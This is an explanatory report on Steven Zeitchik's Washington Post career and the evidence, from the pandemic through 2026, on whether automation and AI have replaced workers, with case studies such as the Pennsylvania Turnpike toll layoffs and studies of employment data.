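# Steven Zeitchik's Washington Post reporting on automation and the future of work

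## Zeitchik's work at The Washington Post and what is documented of his automation reporting

Steven Zeitchik covered the entertainment business, and later technology, for The Washington Post from October 2017 until about 2023. He came to the paper from the Los Angeles Times, where he covered Hollywood. A limited search outside the Post's own archive found no story on automation at work under his name. Such stories may exist, since he was at the Post during the pandemic, when economists and employers argued over whether robots were taking jobs or filling vacancies. Without them, there is no basis for describing how he framed the subject or whom he interviewed.

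### From Hollywood to the technology team

Zeitchik covered film and Hollywood for the Los Angeles Times from 2009 to 2017, after entertainment jobs at Variety and The Hollywood Reporter. His beat included some technology. In September 2017, he wrote about a plan by Hollywood figures and the largest American theater chain to popularize virtual reality among people who did not want to buy a headset.

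The Post hired him that same month. Roush (2017), in *Washington Post hires Zeitchik to cover business of entertainment*, reproduced the memo in which two of the paper's financial editors announced the hire to staff. They wrote that he would start on October 23 and work from New York, with frequent trips to Los Angeles. They praised his reporting on cable television, the early development of the musical *Hamilton* and the rise of streaming services, but did not mention automation or labor.

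The date Zeitchik moved toward technology coverage affects which pandemic-era stories could plausibly be his, but no source gives it. His Los Angeles Times author page lists entertainment-business stories as late as March 8, 2019, well after he had left that paper. These later stories are probably reprints from the Post. The last is about the talent company Endeavor returning a $400 million Saudi investment, so he was still on something like his original beat in early 2019.

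The evidence after that is vaguer. The Hollywood Reporter hired him in 2024. *Hollywood Reporter hires Zeitchik as an editor* (Roush, 2024) quotes its announcement, which described his Post beat as the business of entertainment "as well as AI, VR, crypto". This suggests that his beat widened rather than switched. A second announcement, in *Hollywood Reporter names Zeitchik senior editor for tech and politics* (Roush, 2025), called him a "key member" of the Post's technology team and mentioned his reporting on the White House and Hollywood during Donald Trump's first term, which ended in January 2021. Neither announcement gives a year for the change. One of his AI stories took Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as its starting point, so he was writing about AI by some point after February 2022.

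A Post story from 2020 or 2021 about robots in a restaurant or warehouse therefore dates from the period when Zeitchik's beat is least certain. A colleague on the technology or economics staff could just as easily have written it, and only the byline would confirm the author.

The two announcements also differ on how long he stayed, with the first giving five and a half years and the second six. Counting from October 2017, that puts his departure in the spring or autumn of 2023. He later founded Mind and Iron, a newsletter that the Toronto innovation center MaRS describes as a look at technological change "from a human perspective".

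### Four terms, in one warehouse

Forecasters had expected warehouse workers to lose their jobs to machines. O'Brien (2019), in *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt*, reported that many were instead getting used to working beside them.

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. A warehouse that buys robots to carry goods its staff used to carry has automated that task, whatever happens to the staff. Displacement is the loss of a job, or much of its work, to a machine, as when the warehouse then needs fewer people and lets some go. A robot augments work when it helps a worker do the job without replacing them, for example by carrying goods while the worker picks items from the shelves. Reskilling is training for different tasks when the old ones shrink, such as teaching a former carrier to maintain the robots.

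The same purchase can do all of this at once, to different people, and descriptions of it can vary with who gives them. O'Brien reported that robot makers said their machines should take over the dullest and most strenuous tasks, but also found that the machines were creating new kinds of stress for the people beside them. A reporter who spoke only to the makers would write about augmentation and miss the stress. A reporter's choice of sources therefore matters a great deal on this beat, and the lack of any record of Zeitchik's choices is a real gap.

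### What carries his name

The only independent account found of a Post story by Zeitchik on AI concerns weapons. *Russia's invasion of Ukraine reminds of an even scarier future possibility*, an unsigned and undated summary, credits him with arguing that the fighting in Ukraine hinted at grimmer battlefields to come, although there was no sign yet that either army had used "slaughterbots", the summary's word for algorithms that help decide where and when a weapon fires. This one-sentence account is in another writer's words and names nobody he interviewed. It shows that he wrote about the dangers of AI while at the Post, but not what he thought about automation in workplaces such as warehouses or call centers.

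Even less is available in his own words. The 2025 announcement quotes him as "fascinated by both technology and politics as transformative forces", but this describes his interests and dates from about two years after he left the paper.

Some of the Post's stories on automation at work in these years could easily be misattributed to Zeitchik. A colleague wrote the June 2019 story on Walmart's robots, *As Walmart turns to robots, it's the human workers who feel like machines* (Harwell, 2019). *COVID Is Causing Increased Use of Automation In Workforce* (2021), from the consultancy LRI, discusses a May 2021 Post story on the pandemic and automation. *Robots Learning to Pick and Sort* (2022), in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses another Post story, on robots that can see, grasp and sort objects. Neither piece names the Post reporter, so the two stories they discuss don't belong in an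 account of Zeitchik's work.

Zeitchik's views also can't be inferred from the Post's general position on automation, because these stories do not share one. Harwell's headline is about workers who feel like machines. In LRI's retelling, the 2021 story presented robots as a way for short-staffed companies to fill orders they would otherwise turn down. The story on sorting robots, as Issues in Science and Technology summarized it, instead described machines taking over jobs that people had long thought only humans could do.

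## The pandemic debate over robots and jobs, 2020 to 2022

When Covid-19 closed workplaces in March 2020, many economists expected employers to replace more people with machines and keep the machines after the pandemic, though others doubted it. Zeitchik has no documented role in this debate.

### Why the pandemic seemed likely to speed automation

Employers normally compare a robot's cost with the wages it would save. Covid-19 changed that comparison because workers who stood close together could infect one another. A machine can't catch the virus, and placing one between two workers keeps them apart. Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, made this point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Butler on wheels, robot cutting salad*, published in December 2020. He added that unions would hardly insist on their members standing side by side and getting sick. *Infection risk at work, automatability,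 and employment*, a study of Austrian employment from 2015 to 2021, supports the idea. Higher infection risk was associated with lower employment only in occupations that machines could take over.

The pandemic also moved shopping online. Online retailers often use more automation than stores do, so spending shifted toward more automated businesses even if no store bought a robot.

The recession was another reason to expect automation. Ethan Pollack of the Aspen Institute, a policy research organization, told the Inquirer that companies often automate in downturns because borrowing is cheap and they can blame job cuts on the economy. Axios' *Coronavirus speeds the way for robots in the workplace*, from April 2020, cited a study of three earlier recessions in which 88% of the lost jobs were in routine occupations that machines could do.

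US taxes also favored automation. The Inquirer reported that capital, including machinery, was taxed at about 5% and labor at about 25%. These figures match those in Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* put the effective tax on labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, and estimated that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

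In a simplified example, a worker wants $75 after tax to do a task, and the owner of a machine wants $90. Without taxes, the worker would be cheaper. But with a 25% tax on labor the employer pays $100 for the worker, and with a 5% tax on capital it pays about $95 for the machine, so it chooses the machine. This tax advantage existed before the pandemic and can't by itself explain a surge in automation in 2020, but it made employers more willing to automate once they had another reason to.

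### Why firms might not go back

David Autor, an economist at MIT, argued that the changes would outlast the virus. "These are kind of one-way transitions," he said at a Philadelphia Fed webinar in September 2020. Stay-at-home orders and distancing rules created a temporary labor shortage, and firms learned to operate with fewer people, which they would still know how to do when workers became available again. Autor and Reynolds (2020), in *The Nature of Work after the COVID Crisis*, called this process "automation forcing". Some of the methods needed no new machines. Several small and mid-size manufacturers, for example, told MIT interviewers that they had rearranged their production lines to use less labor without losing output.

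Autor and Reynolds saw a weakness in this argument. If the recession left millions of people looking for work, labor would be cheap and firms would have less reason to invest in machines. They thought this would only delay automation until the labor market tightened. That makes the prediction hard to test early, since a lack of automation during a slump would not count against it.

They were also more worried about remote work than about robots, and wrote that automation had almost nothing to do with the unemployment of 2020. Office workers who stay home need fewer cleaners, security guards, taxi drivers and restaurant staff, and such services employed about one in four American workers. Employment figures record a janitor's job lost to an empty office in the same way as one lost to a machine. MIT's *2020 Final Report* (2020), from the task force on work to which both belonged, was similarly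 cautious about blaming robots. Its research did not confirm that they were driving workers off factory floors. The problem it found was that most workers had received very little of the gains from rising productivity.

### The Pennsylvania Turnpike

The Pennsylvania Turnpike became a standard example of pandemic automation because it cut about 500 jobs after switching to electronic tolling in March 2020, but the Turnpike Commission had already planned the switch. It studied cashless tolling in 2011 and tested it on parts of the road from 2016, according to its press release, reproduced in TollRoadsNews' *PA Turnpike Announces 500 Fare-Collection Layoffs Due to Coronavirus Impacts* (2020).

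The Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission stopped taking cash on March 16, 2020, and called the measure temporary. That day its chief executive, Mark Compton, wrote to employees that the full conversion to cashless tolling would still happen in October 2021 and that affected workers could stay until at least January 2022. The letter appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania Turnpike toll collectors are blindsided by sudden layoff* (2020). *Pennsylvania Turnpike to lay off 500 employees, make cashless tolling permanent* (Tierney, 2020) reported that on June 2 the commission made the change permanent and announced layoffs covering roughly a quarter of its workforce.

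The plan to automate predated the pandemic, which brought the layoffs forward by about a year and a half. The lost time mattered to the collectors, who earned $20 to $25 an hour and expected severance of $700 per year of service. For Bobby DiPolo, a collector for 17 years, that came to $11,900, or about three months' pay.

Compton gave health and money as reasons. If one collector tested positive, the interchange had to close, which shut down the whole ticket system. Traffic had fallen by almost half, and toll revenue for the fiscal year was down by more than $100 million. The commission also owed $14 billion, according to The Bond Buyer's *Coronavirus spurs toll layoffs at debt-laden Pennsylvania Turnpike*. The Teamsters, the collectors' union, accused officials of using Covid-19 as an excuse and pointed out that its members had ratified a new contract two weeks before the announcement.

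Other toll roads' decisions give the union's complaint some support. The New Jersey Turnpike and the New York State Thruway faced the same virus but went back to taking cash, so infection risk alone can't explain Pennsylvania's decision. A nearly finished conversion and a large budget shortfall probably mattered at least as much, which fits Pollack's account of why firms automate in recessions.

A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *As COVID-19 wanes, employers are accelerating the use of robots* described different outcomes for two former collectors. Mike Kelly, 58, had paid for a course in driving heavy vehicles and was later reimbursed. He was back at the turnpike driving snowplows and maintenance trucks, with pay and benefits at least as good as before. Kelly Armour, 53, was living on unemployment benefits and did not know what she would do when they and her severance ran out. Retraining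 worked for Mike Kelly partly because he could pay the fee up front and the turnpike had a vacancy.

### What employers said they would do

In October 2020 the World Economic Forum reported that 43% of the businesses it surveyed expected technology to shrink their workforce, while 34% expected technology to expand it. It also forecast that people and machines would split work tasks equally by 2025. *Study: COVID speeds up human vs machine standoff over work* (Keaten, 2020) reported the Forum's estimate that 85 million jobs would be eliminated worldwide and 97 million created. Although the first figure caused alarm, the forecast was for a net gain of 12 million jobs.

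The 43% figure is weak evidence of later job losses. It counts businesses, not jobs, so employment would rise if 43 firms each cut one position and 34 each added two. The survey covered only 291 executives worldwide, according to CalMatters, a California news organization. They answered during a recession, and their plans could change if customers returned or machines cost more than expected. CalMatters reported that more than eight in ten employers planned more automation, while the Los Angeles Times reported half, perhaps because they drew on different questions.

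CalMatters also reported a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that the trend would displace an additional 8.4 million American workers by 2030. But McKinsey's model included remote work and online shopping as well as automation, so the number isn't an estimate of jobs lost to robots. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, doubted that the acceleration would be large. "My hunch is it could be just a blip, but I could be wrong," he said.

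### Stores, warehouses and services

Job losses were clearest in retail, where their cause was also hardest to identify. In November 2020 American retailers employed 500,000 fewer people than a year earlier, although retail sales were at a record. Much of the change came from sales moving online and store chains going bankrupt. Higher sales with fewer workers could also suggest automation, and some grocery stores did use robots to check their shelves. Autor and Reynolds expected the pandemic to compress years of decline in store jobs into a few months.

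In warehouses and trucking, online orders created work while machines reduced the need for it. Mehta and Levy (2020), in *Warehousing, Trucking, and Technology*, compared this to a tug of war and judged that the job gains were "winning decisively" so far. They expected automation to become much stronger in eight to ten years. Amazon, which already used many robots, was trying to hire 100,000 people in the spring of 2020.

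Employees at all levels of warehouse and logistics companies generally told Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Matt Beane of UC Santa Barbara that their companies were not adding large new robots. A company has to connect such robots to its information network and usually has to reorganize its work around them. Brynjolfsson said in Stanford HAI's *How the Pandemic Could Usher in the Era of Plug-and-Play Robots* (2020) that this integration can cost ten times as much as the robots. Productivity falls at first and may take years to rise, which is a problem for a warehouse already struggling to fill its orders.

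The companies wanted smaller machines that they could install quickly, such as an automatic bagger that packs 1,200 items an hour and can be working in a new position within a day. This preference helps to reconcile the interviews with later robot orders in North America, which were 20% higher in the first quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported that many industries were buying smaller mobile robots, so the rise in orders doesn't show that companies were building warehouses without people.

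Hotels tried check-in kiosks and delivery robots, and airports used robots to spray disinfectant. McKinsey predicted that 4.3 million jobs in customer and food service would disappear permanently. These were also the jobs most exposed to restaurant closures and canceled trips, so a fall in employment in 2020 was weak evidence that machines were replacing workers.

### Employers, unions and workers

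Employers and robot makers mostly described robots as helping workers rather than replacing them. Procter & Gamble said robots on its assembly lines let it keep more people at work while spacing them apart. Matt Tyler, who runs Vickers Engineering, a Michigan parts maker, said he could not have found enough people for assembly work at his starting wage of $15 an hour. He had also hired engineers for jobs that did not exist at the company 15 years earlier.

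These claims may well be true of current employees, but they apply less to people a company no longer needs to hire. Nyika Allen, Albuquerque's aviation director, did not expect her five new robots to eliminate the jobs of the 50 custodians at the city's two airports, but she suggested that overall airport employment could shrink as shops and baggage screening were automated too. Tyler was short of workers at $15 an hour, and higher pay might have filled some of the same positions.

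Union leaders were wary of the machines but did not reject them outright. Mark Lauritsen of the United Food and Commercial Workers accepted that meatpackers would automate to avoid more disruption from the virus, but called "unbridled" automation a threat. Georg Leutert of IndustriALL, a global union federation, said autoworkers were nervous and needed help learning new skills. The toll collectors were angrier. "I was only essential when it suited them," Armour said of the turnpike.

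### Looking for automation in the job figures

Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, looked for the effect in national data in *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?*. They combined monthly employment figures from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, with estimates by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of how likely it was that technology could take over each occupation. They called an occupation automatable if its probability was at least 70%. In January 2020, automatable occupations, including cashiers and waiters, had 61.3 million jobs, and the remaining occupations had 91.1 million.

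By April, employment had fallen 21.9% in automatable occupations and 10.6% in the others, a gap of 11.3 percentage points. By August the gap had narrowed to 4.2 points, or about 2.6 million jobs.

The 2.6 million figure is not a count of jobs taken by machines, because Ding and Saenz Molina acknowledged that they could not observe automation itself. Their data don't distinguish a waiter whose restaurant has closed from one replaced by a tablet. To reduce the problem, they compared occupations with similar exposure to the pandemic. Among jobs that people can't do from home, automatable ones fell 26.0% by April and the others 15.2%, and a gap of 5.7 points remained in August. This comparison helps, but it still groups nurses with waiters, and the pandemic did not reduce the need for nurses as it did for waiters. The overall gap also narrowed, which suggests that employers were bringing people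 back.

In August the gap in job losses between automatable and other jobs was 7.0 points for minority workers and 1.9 points for non-Hispanic white workers. Chernoff and Warman, in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, had found that women with low to middle wages and education held the riskiest jobs. In the Philadelphia data, women lost more jobs overall, but the gap was larger for men, at 5.2 points compared with 3.3 for women.

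The case for permanent job losses relied on evidence from the previous recession. Employment in automatable occupations fell 9.7% from 2007 to 2010, and by 2018 it was only 1.0% above its 2007 level, while employment in other occupations had grown 11.0%. But that recession took about two years to reach its lowest point, whereas almost 60% of the jobs lost by April 2020 had returned by August.

### Did the acceleration last?

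Later studies show little sign of a broad and lasting surge in automation, although they too measure employment or job advertisements rather than machines.

The long labor surplus that Autor and Reynolds feared did not arrive. By spring 2021 there were more open jobs than available workers, according to ADP Research's *The pandemic changed the U.S. labor market* (2025). A year later, Korberg and Bahat argued in *Our obsession with robots was a distraction from the real threats* (2022) that experts had worried about robots when they should have listened to workers about low pay, childcare and unpredictable schedules. The labor shortage shows that pandemic automation had not caused mass unemployment, but it doesn't refute Autor, who expected firms to use their labor-saving methods when the labor market was tight.

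Data through 2024 give a better test. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared employment in 70 occupations in 2019 and 2024, using the same Frey and Osborne estimates as the Philadelphia researchers. Average employment fell 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose 8% in low-risk ones. The direction fits the forecasts, but individual occupations varied enormously:

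| Occupation | Estimated automation risk | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | High | −51% |
| Dishwashers | High | −8% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | High | +28% |
| Hotel maids and housekeeping cleaners | Moderate | −8% |
| Customer service representatives | Moderate | −7% |

Industrial truck operators, including forklift drivers, had an estimated 93% chance of automation. Their numbers grew by more than a quarter, which is consistent with Mehta and Levy's account of warehouse demand.

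The averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. Employment of models rose 131%, which lifts the high-risk average considerably. Without them, it would be about −6%. The 70 occupations also leave out cashiers, retail salespeople and waiters, who were central to the pandemic debate. Broady and colleagues stress that their comparison does not show what caused any of the changes.

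German evidence suggests that the pandemic changed jobs more through remote work than through robots. In *Do Economic Crises Reshape the Skill Content of Jobs?*, Benner, Heuer and colleagues (2025) studied 11 million online job advertisements from 2017 to 2024, comparing jobs that people could easily do from home with jobs that they could not. Most of the changes in the skills employers asked for faded within one to three years. Demand for manual skills stayed lower, but the main lasting increase was in demand for interpersonal skills, which the researchers attribute to hybrid work. Firms had bought digital tools mainly to keep their staff working, not to replace them. Germany subsidized shorter hours to prevent layoffs, so American employers may have behaved differently.

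The strongest signs of acceleration come from parts of Latin America. *Is the Covid-19 pandemic fast-tracking automation in developing countries?* (Bonilla, Flórez and colleagues, 2023) found that the gap between more and less automatable occupations in Colombia was larger and lasted longer for workers over 40, and that automation affected women more severely. *Technological change and employment following the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic in Mexico* (Conde, Filippo and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on total employment up to mid-2022. Automatable jobs grew more slowly only in the formal sector, where firms are more likely to adopt new technology. The researchers suggest that Mexico's large informal workforce slowed automation, and note that low labor costs also discourage firms from automating. Autor and Reynolds had expected cheap labor to have the same effect in the United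 States.

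## Zeitchik's later writing on AI and jobs, and the evidence since 2023

After leaving the Post, Zeitchik founded the newsletter Mind and Iron. Its May 30, 2025 issue was titled "So which jobs are safe from AI and which are toast?" The evidence since then is mixed. Demand for some freelance writing and coding has dropped sharply, but by July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics could find no material rise in US unemployment caused by AI.

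### The newsletter and the Hollywood job

Mind and Iron is a free weekly newsletter. The MaRS speaker profile *Steven Zeitchik* describes the newsletter's subject as how AI "and all that follows" will affect people's lives in "profound but tangible ways". Work is only a small part of that. The twelve issues that Zeitchik listed from March 14 to June 20, 2025, covered vaccines, woolly mammoths, gene editing and speeding as well as AI, and only the May 30 issue has jobs in its title. A few others came close, including one in May about a company building an AI scientist and one in April for which he promised "the argument for machine-generated movies".

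The jobs issue was subtitled "Our guide to self-protection", so Zeitchik was offering readers advice as well as a forecast. Neither the title nor the subtitle names an occupation, so they don't show what he thinks about any particular job. The word "toast" may also overstate his view, since headlines are often blunter than the articles below them.

The Hollywood Reporter made Zeitchik senior editor for technology and politics in March 2025, and he was still publishing the newsletter on June 20. According to the announcement, which Roush reproduced, he would cover how AI and technology affect entertainment and continue to write and edit The Race, the magazine's awards columns. It also mentioned that he held a certificate in AI from MIT's business school and had followed AI's "potential to overhaul the media and entertainment industries". The magazine's phrase isn't a prediction about employment.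 A limited search found no Hollywood Reporter article by him on AI and jobs.

After his appointment, Zeitchik discussed AI in Hollywood on a program on KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco. The host, Rachael Myrow, asked whether AI would end the careers of set designers, visual effects specialists and actors who aren't superstars. She mentioned a first-time director who had made a feature film for $2,000, with no actors or cameras, and shown it at the Tribeca festival. That film took no work from anyone if nobody would have paid for a conventional version, though it's easy to see why it would worry a camera crew. Jobs are threatened when studios use the same tools on films they would otherwise have hired people to make.

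According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. The figures don't separate work lost to AI from work that studios canceled or moved elsewhere, and writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023. That year IATSE, the union that represents many film crews, said it accepted AI as a tool for its members so long as they didn't lose jobs to it.

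### Can anyone sort jobs into safe and doomed?

Two months after Zeitchik's jobs issue, Microsoft published its own ranking of jobs by how likely generative AI was to affect them. Fortune (2025) reported that healthcare and blue-collar jobs, such as roofing, ranked as the least likely to be affected, and communications jobs as the most likely.

Rankings like this usually measure AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. Suppose a press officer can draft releases twice as fast with AI. Her employer might keep half as many press officers, or keep them all and put out twice as many releases. Her exposure is the same in both cases, but whether she keeps her job depends partly on how many releases the employer wants.

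Lists of safe jobs have a related problem, which is that most jobs are bundles of connected tasks. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, used gardening as an example. Martin Wolf, the Financial Times' chief economics commentator, had suggested that gardener was probably the safest job in the world. The next morning the newspaper ran an article on automated irrigation, pest detectors, laser scarecrows and a solar-powered weeding robot. A client who installs automatic irrigation no longer needs a gardener to do the watering, but may still need one for other tasks.

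Some technology executives argue along the same lines. In interviews with Platformer, a technology newsletter, James Manyika of Google explained why a task is much easier to automate than a job, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human work would resist automation. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that software engineering as people know it was over, but predicted that a new profession of "builders" would create more jobs than the change destroyed. All three work for companies that sell AI products and have an interest in reassuring the public, and Platformer raised the possibility that they were "soft-selling the disruption". Manyika's distinction is sound whatever his motives, but Cherny's prediction needs evidence about how many builders employers will want.

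AI that can do individual tasks but not whole jobs also threatens some workers much more than others. A freelancer often sells one task at a time, such as an article or a piece of code, and a client who can get that from a machine has no other reason to hire the freelancer. Some of the clearest losses have been in freelance work. Ozge Demirci of Imperial College London's business school found that demand on online freelance platforms fell by about 30% for writing and 20% for software work after generative AI tools arrived, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Demirci attributes the drop to AI's ability to produce credible text and code quickly and cheaply, which is often enough for a client with basic needs.

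These percentages don't necessarily apply to staff writers and programmers. A staff writer also interviews people, checks facts and works with editors, and an employer who cut the job would have to replace or reassign that work. A 30% fall in demand on the platforms also doesn't mean that 30% of freelance writers stopped working, since many have clients elsewhere. But the fall does show that AI can reduce paid work without any company announcing a layoff.

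### Amodei's warning and the unemployment rate

Zeitchik's jobs issue came out two days after the best-known warning on the subject, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) on May 28. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people don't have jobs. Axios added that other AI executives had privately shared the same concern.

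Fourteen months later, Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an assessment that found no material rise in US unemployment caused by AI (Fortune, 2026). Fortune presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, whose framing had by then "shifted considerably".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was describing what could happen and McCrory what had happened so far. The national unemployment rate is also poorly suited to detecting job losses among a small group. The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so if AI put 300,000 junior office workers out of work and none of them found another job, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. And a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a café counts as employed. McCrory's finding is good evidence that mass unemployment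 had not arrived by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether young office workers were having a harder time.

Other executives have retreated too. Newport noted in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted being "pretty wrong" in predicting that AI would automate large numbers of jobs. Newport suspected that such changes of tone reflected public relations more than a change of mind. If so, they are weak evidence about the future of jobs, as the earlier warnings were.

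Outside experts remain divided, mostly over scale and timing. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* covered a statement by 200 economists and AI leaders that something big was happening. Yet most of the seven experts on the newsletter's podcast had doubted that AI would cause mass long-term unemployment, but agreed that it would probably change most jobs dramatically.

In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, the researcher Molly Kinder described a possibility between those outcomes, a "messy middle period" that could last for decades, with real pain among office workers and people early in their careers even if there is never a jobs apocalypse. She expects white-collar workers to suffer first and most, whereas the pandemic debate centered on cashiers, waiters and warehouse staff. She bases part of her case on an OpenAI dataset that estimates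 the AI exposure of individual tasks, which researchers can combine into estimates for jobs and sectors. The dataset is a reasonable guide to where AI will be used first, but like Microsoft's list, it can't show how many exposed workers will lose their jobs.

### Who could find other work

A worker's prospects also depend on what happens after a job disappears. A study associated with GovAI, an AI policy research organization, and the Brookings Institution tried to account for this by combining occupations' exposure to AI with estimates of how well their workers could adapt. Manning and Aguirre, the researchers, found that most workers whose jobs AI might transform or eliminate could recover, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But 6.1 million people were both highly exposed and in the group with the lowest estimated adaptability. Most were clerical and administrative workers, including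 secretaries.

About 86% of them, or roughly 5.2 million, were women. Mark Muro of Brookings, who assessed the research's policy implications, worried that these workers "may be out of sight and out of mind" to policymakers. Public argument about AI and jobs has tended to focus on programmers, writers and new graduates, some of whom are better placed to find other work.

The study suggests that a useful guide to self-protection would consider workers' circumstances as well as their jobs' exposure. Two people with equally exposed jobs may need quite different help, as the Pennsylvania Turnpike's former toll collectors did. Advice to retrain does little for someone who can't afford the course or has no employer nearby who wants the new skill. However, the study estimates adaptability in advance, and the 6.1 million are people at risk, not people who have lost their jobs.

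### Blaming AI for layoffs

Company announcements are a poor way to count the jobs lost to AI, because some companies have a reason to exaggerate its role. Blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons is known as AI washing. It lets executives sound forward-looking instead of admitting that sales are down or that the company hired too many people.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused other executives of doing this. Newport quotes him calling the AI explanation "lazy" and "just a way for them to sound smart". Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang has an interest in the public not associating them with layoffs. His accusation is also general, and doesn't establish that any particular company misled anyone.

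Checking whether AI replaced workers takes more evidence than a company's announcement. If a company says that AI replaced 500 customer service agents, it should have had a working system before the cuts, and that system should be answering the questions the agents used to answer. If the company had only bought the software, or soon hired cheaper agents in another country, AI was at most part of the reason for the cuts. The turnpike blamed Covid-19 for layoffs it had already planned for a later date, and a company could blame AI in a similar way.

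The errors are not all in the same direction. A company can automate a good deal of work without laying anyone off if it stops replacing people who leave, and it then has no layoffs to announce.
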